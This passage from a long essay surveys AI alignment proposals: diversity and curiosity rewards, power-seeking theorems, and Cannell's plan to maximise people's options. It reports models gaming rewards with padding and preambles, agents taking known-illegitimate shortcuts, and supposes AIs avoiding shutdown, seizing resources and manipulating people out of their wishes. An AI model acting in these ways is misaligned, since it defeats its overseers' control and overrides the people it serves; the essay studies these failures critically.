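The quality threshold did not prevent every exploit. In some cases the model still mixed languages unless the researchers penalised the mixing directly. Another model exploited the quality score's bias towards long answers by opening its replies with pointless preambles. Removing the preambles raised its score on a separate quality test by about 20 per cent.

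Other researchers have tried capping the reward or giving the judge better instructions. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct answers. Requiring correctness alone would not have stopped the padding about Bobby's dog, which followed a correct answer, but the cap limits how much a model can gain from such padding. *RISE-RL* (2026) instructs a judge to ignore swapped names, places and synonyms, and not to count incoherent text as diversity. *Creative Priming* (2026) leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write text that prompts it towards different ideas.

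Diversity rewards can also prevent reward hacking. The model in *RebuttalAgent* (2026), which drafts replies to academic reviewers, learned to fill in a template that scored well on format and content. A bonus for differing from a set of stock replies made its writing more varied. Diversity was one of several terms in the reward, and the others already described a good reply.

A more basic suggestion is to stop treating diversity as a goal. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes diversity as a sensible response to uncertainty about what people want. A host who doesn't know whether a guest eats meat might cook two dishes, but would cook only one if they knew. An AI built on this principle would offer variety only where people could plausibly want different things, so it would have no reason to add a paragraph about a dog. But its designers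 would have to specify what people could plausibly want, and diversity appealed to Musk and others partly because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

### The case for a curious superintelligence

Musk argues that an AI would lose information by wiping out humanity, which would hold even if the AI were not kind. The argument is strongest if an AI could neither predict nor recreate people, their languages and their history because they result from billions of years of accidents. Musk also thinks that making an AI curious avoids the question of whose morality to program, and he worries that an AI taught a moral code could come to follow the opposite of that code.

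The Atari experiments offer some support. Curious agents avoided death because it returned them to a state they already knew, and an emptied Earth might similarly be dull to an AI that had already studied Mars. But the games were designed so that curiosity would lead to success. The real world wasn't, so the most informative course of action need not be good for people.

Scott Alexander rejects the plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, though he sympathises with Musk's reluctance to impose one culture's morality. He points out that an AI could find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, and might let half of humanity flourish while making the other half suffer as a control group. This seems right, because Musk's argument gives an AI a reason to keep people in existence but not to keep them happy or free.

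Interest can also run out. Alexander notes that scientists have made colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, and once they found out, they went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Curiosity rewards based on prediction error fade by design, because the agent stops earning reward from whatever it understands. An AI with this reward would have less reason to keep people as it came to understand them better.

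Even an AI that stayed interested in people might not need real ones. It could dissect a few thousand, learn the general principles and run simulations, perhaps with people as simple as the citizens in the game SimCity. Such a crude simulation would arguably be a poor source of surprises, because it contains only what its maker already understands. The AI would then have a reason to keep some real people to check its simulations against, but it could hold enough of them in a laboratory.

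Alexander shares Patel's doubt that people would remain the most interesting thing an AI could make. He suggests that sentient lizard-people might be more interesting, especially once the AI had studied humans for a thousand years. The AI might also find people interesting for the wrong reason. If the most complex thing about people turned out to be how fingerprints form, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed people nutrient sludge.

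Alexander's last objection to the goal itself is that random noise may score higher than people on a formal definition of curiosity, as it would if the goal were to maximise entropy. He suspects that most formal definitions would have a superstimulus of this kind, which people find very boring but which scores higher than anything they care about. The noisy television is a small example, and the twitching robot would be another.

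### Could anyone install the goal?

These objections assume that developers can give an AI the goal they intend, which Alexander doubts. Suppose they reward an AI whenever it acts curiously, and it explores the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune. That behaviour fits at least two goals they didn't intend. The AI might have learned to maximise its knowledge of every atom in the solar system, in which case emptying the solar system would leave it perfectly informed. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would complicate the world it is trying to understand.

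Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence. Their example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims. We can infer little about a superintelligence from the incident, but it shows that a company trying to build a truth-seeking AI could not reliably control what its instructions produced.

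Alexander adds that a mistake about this goal would be hard to undo. If Musk had an AI that followed orders, he could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people, but an AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey him.

### Are people worth their resources?

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even if developers succeeded in making an AI care about truth above all else, it would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. The land and electricity that keep a city's residents comfortable could run computers or a particle accelerator instead. The argument holds even if the AI still finds people interesting, as long as something else would teach it more for the same resources.

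People usually reply that matter is plentiful. Jupiter is available, and Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI could leave people alone and give up almost nothing. This reply is stronger if research has diminishing returns, because an AI would probably learn very little from the billionth particle accelerator, while Earth's living things are unique.

But an AI could use Earth's resources for something new rather than more of what it already had. It would compare people with the most informative thing it could make from the same matter, and if people lost that comparison, even the small amount of resources they use would count against keeping them. An AI that had not yet reached Jupiter would also have to start with nearby resources. And if it did keep people for their variety, a few million might provide almost as much of it as eight billion.

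Another reply is that ecosystems and cultures keep generating novelty, so an AI need not lose interest in them. Species evolve, languages change, and people invent new kinds of music. An AI that understood everyone alive today would still not know what their descendants would do. This is a fair answer to the example of the rats, at least for an AI that looks far enough ahead. But it gives the AI a reason to keep some open-ended process going, not necessarily the ecosystems and cultures that exist now. Wars and plagues also produce things that nobody has seen before, and an AI might design ecosystems that change faster than ours.

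### Does learning progress save the idea?

Schmidhuber's measure is the best answer to the objection about noise. An AI rewarded for learning progress would gain nothing from random static, as the grid experiment confirms. Schmidhuber later extended the idea to compression, rewarding an agent for finding a shorter description of what it has observed. This looks much more like scientific curiosity, since a physicist who finds one law behind a thousand measurements has found a much shorter description of them.

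Yudkowsky has objected that a machine could supply unlimited progress of this kind without teaching anyone anything worth knowing. For example, the AI could build a box that prints a million encrypted digits, which look random, so the AI cannot compress them. The box then reveals a short key that lets the AI work out every digit. The AI can now compress the million digits to a few lines, which counts as a huge discovery, and the box starts again with a new key. The AI would get far more reward from the box than from human history, because people produce surprising patterns slowly and at irregular intervals.

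The box is hypothetical, but the learning-progress agents in the OMNI experiments showed a weaker form of the same failure when they kept practising collecting different amounts of wood. Their improvement was real, but the measure did not account for how trivial the task was.

A designer could refuse to count progress on patterns that the AI had created itself. That would rule out the box, but once the AI had reshaped much of the world, someone would have to decide what counted as its creation. Counting only progress on the fundamental laws of nature would be a clearer rule, because the AI could not invent new laws in order to discover them. But it would then have little reason to be interested in people, since studying them reveals little about those laws.

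## Why do most goals give an agent a reason to gain power and keep its options open?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as resources and survival. An AI that cared only about discovering the laws of nature might ignore people, but it would still want laboratories, electricity and computers, and it could discover nothing once shut down. An AI that made paper clips would want much the same things. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to the way nearly every driver has to refuel, whatever the destination.

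Stephen Omohundro proposed an early version of the thesis for AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. Bostrom's list of convergent aims includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these are ways to gain or keep power. Writers after Bostrom made power the central idea. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell traces the principle to Klyubin and colleagues' 2005 work on empowerment. They compared a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money, which all have more options than their rivals.

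Bostrom's definition combines the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve most goals with the claim that many agents will therefore pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the two and adds a third claim that arguments for catastrophe need, which is that agents will pursue these things so far that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it.

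### Power as average achievable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents the first formal theory of what optimal policies, the ones that earn an agent the most reward, tend to do. It models the world as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns each state a numerical reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of an immediate one.

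For a reward function R, the optimal value V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can expect in total if it starts in state s. This shows how useful the state is for one goal. To measure how useful it is for goals in general, Turner and colleagues average over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step, so power doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

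Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can pick either of two states and stay there will pick the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. With three states the figure is 3/4, and with n states it is n/(n + 1). Each extra state adds less than the one before. The second adds about 0.17 and the hundredth about 0.0001.

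### Three endings against one

Suppose an agent can go left to one end state, or right to a junction from which it can reach any of three. It stays forever in the end state it chooses and cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so the states it passes through on the way don't matter.

If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, whatever the distribution's shape. The right branch leads to three of the four, so the best state is there three times in four, and an agent that knows its rewards will turn right that often.

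The general proof relies on symmetry instead of independence. Suppose the left end state is worth 10 and the three on the right are worth 5, 2 and 0, so the agent goes left. Swapping the 10 with any of the other three numbers makes the agent go right. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers, 6 put the 10 on the left and 18 put it on the right.

Turner and colleagues apply this argument to whole branches of a decision process. If the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, with the states relabelled, then at least as many arrangements of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. The result also requires a condition that rules out other routes into the branches. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) quantified this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If n suitable swaps each turn a preference for the smaller set of outcomes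 into a preference for the larger one, and no two swaps produce the same arrangement, then at least n times as many arrangements favour the larger set. At the fork, n is 3, which again gives three times in four.

In the model, shutdown is a single end state because an agent can't leave it. If the agent could instead end up in any of 1,000 other end states, and all the rewards differ, shutdown is best in only one of every 1,001 ways of assigning those rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghost, including many unrelated to the game's score.

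Turner and Tadepalli show that the argument doesn't require an agent to find the best possible policy, which real AI systems rarely do. The agent only has to be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a weak learner that never finds its way out of the first room is not retargetable, because no change of reward will send it anywhere else. A learner that explores the whole level is retargetable, because it can go wherever the reward is. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally produce more retargetable agents, which seems likely because developers want a general-purpose AI that they can point at many tasks.

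### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

The theorems strongly support the claim that options are useful, but useful things aren't always worth pursuing. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help Gallow achieve his ends but take time he values more than the money. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and develop new technology first. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average across goals, so a state that is extremely valuable for a few goals can have high power even if most goals are better served by other states.

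Gallow tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. He proves that, for any two plans, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. This is compatible with convergence. At the fork, each of the four routes is equally likely to be best, and three of them begin with a right turn.

Gallow finds that Sia favours choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, since the first prize is the best of the five only one time in five. He also finds that she favours plans that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, favours keeping her present desires. The last of these findings is disputed. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, rational agents need not preserve their goals, because an agent that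 drops a goal has not failed to pursue any goal it still has.

Gallow argues that preferring to have more choices is different from preferring to survive. Suppose an agent, Sia, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each time she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so random desires will usually favour playing. The example works only because the model lets Sia care separately about surviving after one round, two rounds and so on. An AI that needed to stay alive to make paper clips would take the safe option at once. The example is therefore better evidence against modelling real agents with random desires than against the idea that agents with ordinary goals value survival.

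Tarsney's conclusion is more favourable but still mixed. He treats a situation as the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries also widen the range in every direction, practically any agent that maximises expected utility will choose it, and will accept at least a small loss or risk to get it. Free information is useful for a similar reason, because an agent can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway.

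Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so how an agent ranks its options can depend on its goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it pick one outcome to have a probability of 1/4, and the other nine have 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with A, because it can rule that outcome out, while B leaves at least a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome does better with B, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will choose when nothing is known about their goals.

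### Counting states and counting goals

Thorstad objects that the result about shutdown depends on representing shutdown as a single state. Suppose designers replaced that state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the AI harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland were large enough, the theorem would imply that most reward functions favour going there, and designers could solve the problem by telling AIs about it. But if a sensible AI would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to what the AI will do.

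The objection seems right, and it is closely related to the problem with the keypad, whose 1,024 patterns counted as 1,024 outcomes although nobody cared which one appeared. The theorem also depends on how somebody divides the world into states. But the objection doesn't affect Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal argument, which doesn't rely on counting. A paper-clip maker would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland because in either case it would make no more paper clips.

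Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's rewards shows little about what it is likely to want. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped is possible, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of reward arrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Training might similarly make harmful goals unlikely in an AI, however many such goals are possible.

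Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is more optimistic about language models. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours for research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence of how a model would behave, because agents in the BAITBENCH tests often recognised a shortcut as illegitimate and took it anyway. But Thorstad is right that the theorems leave out training, so we can't use them to work out how likely a trained AI is to have any particular goal. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI goals are random either, but he says that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

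### From having options to taking them

An agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each can bring about any possible order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Gallow doubts that a preference for having more choices would lead an AI to harm people. Getting rid of humanity might leave the AI with fewer decisions to make, because other agents keep forcing it to make new ones. The result of an attack would also depend on how people responded.

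An AI could also want power, but not enough to do great harm to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power but don't destroy every rival, perhaps because they care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere. A small amount of concern could be enough for an AI too. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an AI with 99 options adds only about 0.0001 to its average achievable value by gaining another, so even a slight dislike of harming people would stop it from taking that option from them.

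That reassurance depends heavily on the goal. If only one state in a million is any good to an AI, a hundredth option improves its chances of having a good one available almost exactly as much as a second did. An AI with such a demanding goal would have reason to keep acquiring options long after an AI with an easily satisfied goal had stopped.

An agent's reason to seek power also depends on how much it could gain. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and shows that no agent that maximises expected utility can expect to do better, by its own standards, than by having it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An AI that could realistically get it would therefore be tempted to try, unless it already expected a very good outcome or would have to give up a lot in the attempt. In a world with many powerful agents, where none could hope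 for that much control, we could infer less from instrumental convergence about what an AI would do.

### An AI that wants variety

Thorstad's objection to random goals matters less for an AI whose designers have successfully given it a known goal, such as diversity. We can then ask whether power would help with that goal, without averaging over other possible goals.

Suppose an AI's goal is to maximise the number of living languages. Controlling schools, broadcasting and migration would help it do this. So would staying in operation, since a later government might prefer everyone to share one language. Parents who wanted their children to grow up speaking English would lower its score, so it would have a reason to overrule them even if it didn't dislike them.

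The same reasoning applies to diversity in general. Extra resources that the AI can leave unused never reduce the greatest diversity it can produce, and they increase it whenever a more diverse future requires them. An AI that wanted the world to be interesting would also benefit from more material to make interesting things and more computing power to find them. Even a curious agent that had settled in front of a noisy television would have a reason to stop anyone from turning off the electricity, because it would lose its reward.

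The conclusion that an AI maximising diversity would seek power rests on several assumptions. The AI must plan for long-term outcomes, and more diversity must always raise its score. Gaining power must also make more diversity possible than it destroys. Finally, the AI must not value people's freedom, or staying within its authority, enough to give up that gain. Even then, it will come into conflict with people only if they want to use the same resources differently or could interfere with its plans.

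The first two assumptions can easily fail when a goal is narrow. The AI fetching milk finishes within the hour and would gain nothing from owning a dairy. A goal that covers the whole world and its entire future has no such stopping point, so in this respect a broader goal makes the incentive stronger.

The AI would have some reason to leave people free, because they can keep producing novelty, but only where their freedom added variety. The parents in the language example are using their freedom to reduce variety.

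### An AI rewarded for its own options

For most agents, power is a means to some other goal, so at some point they have a reason to use it. A paper-clip maker that had gathered enough steel would eventually turn it into paper clips. An AI rewarded for having options has no further goal to use them for, and it loses reward whenever it commits to something that closes off alternatives.

Gallow's distinction between what is useful and what is worth pursuing gives little reassurance about this AI. He values other uses of his time more than trying to become a billionaire, but this AI values only having options. It would still turn down an option that closed off more options than it opened. Thorstad's doubts about random goals don't apply either, because the designers chose this dangerous goal themselves.

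In small simulated worlds, agents that maximise their own empowerment behave sensibly. Cannell lists experiments in which they moved to the centres of rooms, used keys, blocked lava and escaped from predators. A stronger agent's behaviour would depend on how empowerment is measured. An agent with five possible actions at each of ten steps can convey at most 10 × log₂ 5, or about 23 bits, through its actions, and a log file that recorded every action would already let it reach that maximum. Such an AI might seek only to protect itself and its log. If it could add robot arms or extra computers to its set of actions, the maximum would rise and it would have a reason to keep expanding.

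The maximum of Turner and colleagues' measure is less harmless. An agent has the most power in their sense when it can move to any state in one step with certainty and stay there, which is close to what Tarsney calls absolute power. An AI with this as its final goal would score below the maximum as long as people could keep it out of any state, including states where they could no longer switch it off.

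## Is human optionality a safe goal because almost every other goal needs it?

Options help with almost any plan, which is partly why an AI rewarded for its own options would be dangerous. Cannell uses the same fact to argue that an AI rewarded for people's options would be safe.

### Cannell's argument

In its strongest form, the argument of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* runs roughly as follows:

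1. For most long-term goals, a good plan begins by gaining options, through things such as knowledge, health, wealth and influence.
2. The further ahead an agent plans, the more the best plans for different goals resemble one another.
3. Most of what people care about is long-term in this sense, even if they don't yet know what they will want.
4. A very capable AI will be able to estimate how many options a person has, because it needs the same skill to look after its own.
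5. Therefore an AI that maximises people's options will act much as it would if it knew their goals, whatever those turn out to be.

In the comments under the essay, Cannell puts the central claim in symbols. V(w) is how much a person values a state of the world w, and P(w) is how much power she has in it. A planner f picks the sequence of states with the highest total, and β is the discount rate. As β approaches 1,

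f(Σ βᵗ P(wₜ)) ≈ f(Σ βᵗ V(wₜ))

So for someone patient enough, the plan that gives her the most power is about the same as the one that gives her the most of what she values. Cannell limits this claim to a wide class of values, which he thinks includes most people's.

This is also his answer to Goodhart's law. He argues that as the horizon lengthens, the best plans for almost all reasonable goals "collapse to a convergent golden path", and that empowerment estimates this path directly, so looking further ahead would make the proxy more accurate. He adds that the convergence seems fast, since empowerment already helps agents in experiments many orders of magnitude shorter than a human life, which he puts at about 10¹¹ cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms. But an agent that uses empowerment to get around a maze shows only that options are useful there, not that plans for different goals converge.

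Cannell's other argument is that people's values drift, so an AI's predictions of what they will want get worse the further ahead it looks. An AI that allowed for this would treat a very wide range of future values as possible, and he thinks that maximising options amounts to doing well on average across that range. This is probably the best reason to care about options. Parents who save for a newborn don't need to know whether she will become a surgeon or a drummer. But once she chooses drumming, an AI that was merely uncertain about her goals would learn from her choice and help her buy drums, while an AI that maximised her options would still prefer her to keep the money.

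### Shared first steps, different endings

Suppose Ana wants to flood a disused quarry to make a lake, and Ben wants to fill in the same quarry and plant a wood. Either project costs £1 million, including the land. Each of them has £250,000, and an AI can double their money every ten years.

For the first 20 years, the best plan is the same for both of them, and the AI can follow it without knowing who wants what. By then each has £1 million. Ana's best plan is now to buy the quarry and flood it, while Ben's is to buy it and fill it in. An AI that maximises what each of them could still afford will do neither, because buying the quarry would empty the buyer's fund. After 60 years each has £16 million, and the quarry is unchanged. An AI that knew their goals could have satisfied one of them with this quarry, or looked for a second one to satisfy both.

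The example shows a gap in the argument. Two goals can share useful early steps but have different end states, and people mostly care about the end state. The theorems about power don't fill this gap, because they cover which branch most goals favour, not what an agent should do after reaching it.

Patience doesn't fill the gap either, because however patient Ana is, she loses all of the lake's value if the delay never ends. If she discounts the lake by 1 per cent for each year she has to wait, she loses about 63 per cent of its value over a century, but at 0.01 per cent a year she loses only 1 per cent. Cannell's formula is right to the extent that a patient enough person loses almost nothing from any fixed delay.

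Cannell's own essay gives a reason to doubt this inference. He accepts that a selfish AI and an altruistic one would make very similar plans at first and diverge only later, and he calls this bad news because people could not tell them apart. Similar early plans are therefore not enough to make an AI safe, since the selfish AI would have them too.

### Would anyone get to spend their options?

Charlie Steiner, one of the commenters, objected that an AI that only wants him to be powerful would oppose his using the power, because he might use it up. Steven Byrnes (2022), an AI safety researcher, develops the objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. He distinguishes what people want for its own sake, such as beauty, friendship and kittens, from the power they would gather as a means to it. An AI that maximises people's power helps them gather it but opposes their trading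 it for the things they want. Someone with power now can choose to have less later, by spending her money or jumping off a cliff. Byrnes therefore argues that an AI that always wants people to have power later never wants them to have it now, however long they wait.

Cannell replies that power today does serve people's goals later, if the gap between the two is long enough. He imagines an AI that maximises people's power in 2048, when they might be able to upload their minds to computers. Its goal would not depend on how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes accepts that this version avoids the problem, but it does so by changing the goal. Somebody has to choose the date, and until then the AI would still discourage people from using up their power. After that date, it would have no reason either to oppose Ana's lake or to help with it.

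Cannell also argues that much apparent spending only converts one kind of power into another. A night out with friends turns money into social influence, and even a tourist's submarine trip yields a good story. His example of a real exception is an expensive meal eaten at home alone. This argument leaves fewer conflicts, but the AI would still approve of the night out only if it bought more influence than the same money could have bought elsewhere.

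Another commenter cited an AI co-pilot for a simulated spacecraft, which hovered instead of landing when it had too strong an incentive to preserve the pilot's options. Cannell answered that the game was too short to be a fair test, and that landing would preserve the most options if fuel were limited, a crash were fatal and the pilot had years to live after landing. That seems right for the spacecraft, because hovering eventually destroys every option. Saving money doesn't, so the same reply would not work for Ana and her lake.

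### Changing people so that they want power

An AI could avoid the conflict over spending by changing what people want. Steiner compares values that change over time to water running downhill. Some of it stops in a nearby pond, but many rivers reach the same ocean, and "being in the ocean means forgetting where you started." He fears that an AI maximising his power would leave him wanting only power, and would do the same to a sadist or a maker of paper clips.

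Byrnes describes two things an AI could do on Monday to increase someone's earnings from Tuesday onwards. It could earn money for her to use, or it could brainwash her into being more power-hungry so that she earns more herself. He doesn't see how the formula could allow the first and rule out the second. Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people could more easily earn the money itself than brainwash anyone into earning it.

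That answer is fair for earning money but not for spending it. However Ana got her money, spending it on a lake could lower her score, and the AI might be able to talk her out of wanting one in a single conversation. Channel capacity offers some protection because it measures what Ana could do, regardless of what she wants. But her capacity next year depends on what she does this year, so the AI still gains if she loses interest in lakes.

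Cannell concedes much of this. He thinks an AI might use clever words to steer people towards power, and might alter their minds if their minds became the main limit on what they could do. He thinks such changes would probably be in their long-term interest, again because goals converge. When Steiner pressed him, he partly agreed that the AI would erase the practical differences between a person and the "maximally longtermist version" of that person. That version of Ana would never build anything, because the AI never sees a good time to spend.

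### Fun, rest and friendship

An AI that only counts people's options gives no weight to anything they enjoy for its own sake. Cannell thinks this matters less than it seems, because much of fun is a form of empowerment. He thinks video games are fun, for example, because they give players an exaggerated sense of empowerment. He treats sex as the main exception, and expects people who live as software to have any pleasure they like without giving anything up. He points out that evolution optimised for something as simple as reproduction and still produced people with complex values, and he expects the pursuit of power to lead to a varied society in the same way.

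Steiner compares this to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding compression. Music is compressible, but a machine that maximised compressible surprises would not compose any. Friends do give people power, but nobody would arrive at friendship by asking what maximises control. Byrnes suggests that a system of automatic contracts might coordinate people better than trust does, and an AI maximising their power might install it and remove their capacity for friendship. He would count that as a loss even if everyone became more powerful.

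The comparison with evolution provides little evidence about what a much stronger optimiser would preserve, because evolution is a weak one. As Byrnes notes, infants can't calculate which actions will give them power, so people evolved rough substitutes, such as a fear of heights. Many of the things people value may have started as such substitutes, and an AI that could calculate power directly would not need them.

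Cannell says that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value, and that an AI would need to learn the short-term part from people. He gives this as the reason for the "almost" in his title.

### Choices that close off other choices

The AI in *Optimizing for Agency?* would keep people away from addictive stimuli and intervene if it judged that someone had lost agency to an addiction. Many addicts would welcome the help. But the same reasoning would also justify stopping the submarine tourist, who might drown, and a protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree, another of the commenters' examples. Both deliberately give up options for something they care about more.

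Death is the extreme case. A commenter, JenniferRM, asked what the AI would do if a woman wanted to die after 500 years of adventure. Cannell answered that an AI maximising only her options would never favour her death, but one maximising humanity's options might allow some suicides because they would hardly lower the total. She might then be free to choose, but only because her options made so little difference to that total.

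Cannell thinks preventing suicide counts in his favour, because he expects any fully aligned AI to do it. He imagines a happy man called Bob who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. Bob would have wanted protection beforehand, and would probably accept a cure now. The argument is persuasive in Bob's case, but JenniferRM's example involves no illness, and another commenter pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia. Cannell also admits that the convergence clearly fails for agents that want to die, so his argument does not cover at least one kind of goal that some people consider reasonable.

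He also says that an AI that truly wanted to empower people would give them power over itself. Under his measure, Ana's score rises when she gets an off switch, but falls if she presses it when the AI could have kept helping her. The AI would therefore have reason both to give her the switch and to persuade her never to use it.

### Whose options, and which person?

To measure the options Ana will have in 20 years, an AI has to find her in the future it predicts. Cannell takes this to mean that the AI will preserve her identity, because someone it can't find has no options to count. Steiner replies that this makes identity a test the future person has to pass, and that the AI will look for the most powerful thing that passes it. A woman with Ana's face and memories but no interest in lakes might pass. Cannell agrees that recognising the same person over time is much of the challenge, but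 says that any AI meant to serve people will face it. That is true, but an AI that scores more by changing people has a stronger reason to exploit a loose test.

He also leaves open whose options count. He answers "maybe yes" to whether the AI would serve animals, aliens, dead people or fictional beings, depending on how broadly it recognises agents. Cannell says that an AI serving a fixed list of people might try to end reproduction, whereas one serving humanity in general would have less reason to. Byrnes understands the word "empower" in everyday cases, but he had no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle.

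Even among humans, giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* notes that earlier papers had AI agents empower individual humans. With two people, giving Ben an extra million can raise the price Ana has to pay for the quarry. Cannell suggests that treating humanity as one coordinated agent might be enough, though he isn't sure. But a measure of what humanity as a whole could do might be just as high if one person gave all the orders.

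### How much do the repairs bring back?

Cannell suggests matching the AI's discount rate to people's own, so that it stops favouring the distant future so heavily. This adds only one number, or perhaps one for each person, but it only changes how much each year counts. If buying the quarry leaves Ana with fewer options in every later year, the purchase lowers her score at any discount rate. Matching the rates could help only if the lake created enough new options, such as swimming.

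His other repair is to combine options with a learned model of what people value in the short term. The AI might add up the value of the next ten years according to that model, then add a score for the options left at the end. Chess programs similarly search several moves ahead and then estimate the strength of the position.

This repair deals with hoarding, and it may not need to be very accurate to do so. Suppose the AI measures options by the logarithm of Ana's money, so that each doubling adds one bit. Once she has £16 million, spending £1 million reduces her options by only about 0.09 bits, and the AI will buy the quarry if the model assigns the lake a value even slightly above that. The repair is less help with choices that give up nearly everything, such as JenniferRM's example, because the value the model assigns to such a choice has to outweigh almost all of the person's remaining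 options.

But it brings back much of what Cannell hoped to leave out. People enjoy each thing at some particular time, so a model of short-term value that the AI keeps updating eventually has to cover everything they enjoy for its own sake. Designers also have to decide how to weigh the lake against the lost options. In Cannell's favour, learning what Ana wants this year is much easier than predicting what she will want in a century. Byrnes suspects that an AI with good enough learned values wouldn't need the term for options, because it would aim at human flourishing and empower people as a means to it. That may be so, but the learned values will contain errors, and a term for options would give the AI a reason not to sacrifice people's whole future to something it has learned to overvalue.

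JenniferRM proposed a simpler change, based on Clippy, the animated assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office. The AI would offer people ways to empower themselves and let them refuse. It would need to know very little about what Ana values, because she could ask for the lake. But it would need to know whether her decision was really her own. Otherwise, it could persuade her to refuse the lake before offering it.

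In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that there may be no principled line between counsel and manipulation, since even true information can change what someone wants. People usually draw the line by asking whether a choice came from the person's own free will, which they imagine as having no earlier cause. An AI that could predict people well would see that all their choices have causes, some of which are its own remarks. Byrnes also discusses a stopgap by Max Harms, which penalises an AI if people's values differ from what they would have been had it done nothing. Harms admits that this could discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

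Several commenters think Byrnes is too pessimistic. One points out that we don't need to mention free will to call it deception when an AI tells someone falsehoods so that she will act for its ends. A rule against deception would probably catch many of the worst cases. But it would not protect Ana, because the AI could talk her out of the lake by truthfully telling her how much her fund will be worth in 40 years.

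Cannell also replied to this post, granting that manipulating people could sometimes be the best way to maximise their long-term potential. He said that any approach to alignment has to deal with this trade-off, as parents do with their children. But parents usually want their children to settle on something eventually, even if that rules out other options.

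## What happened when AI assistants were trained to increase people's options?

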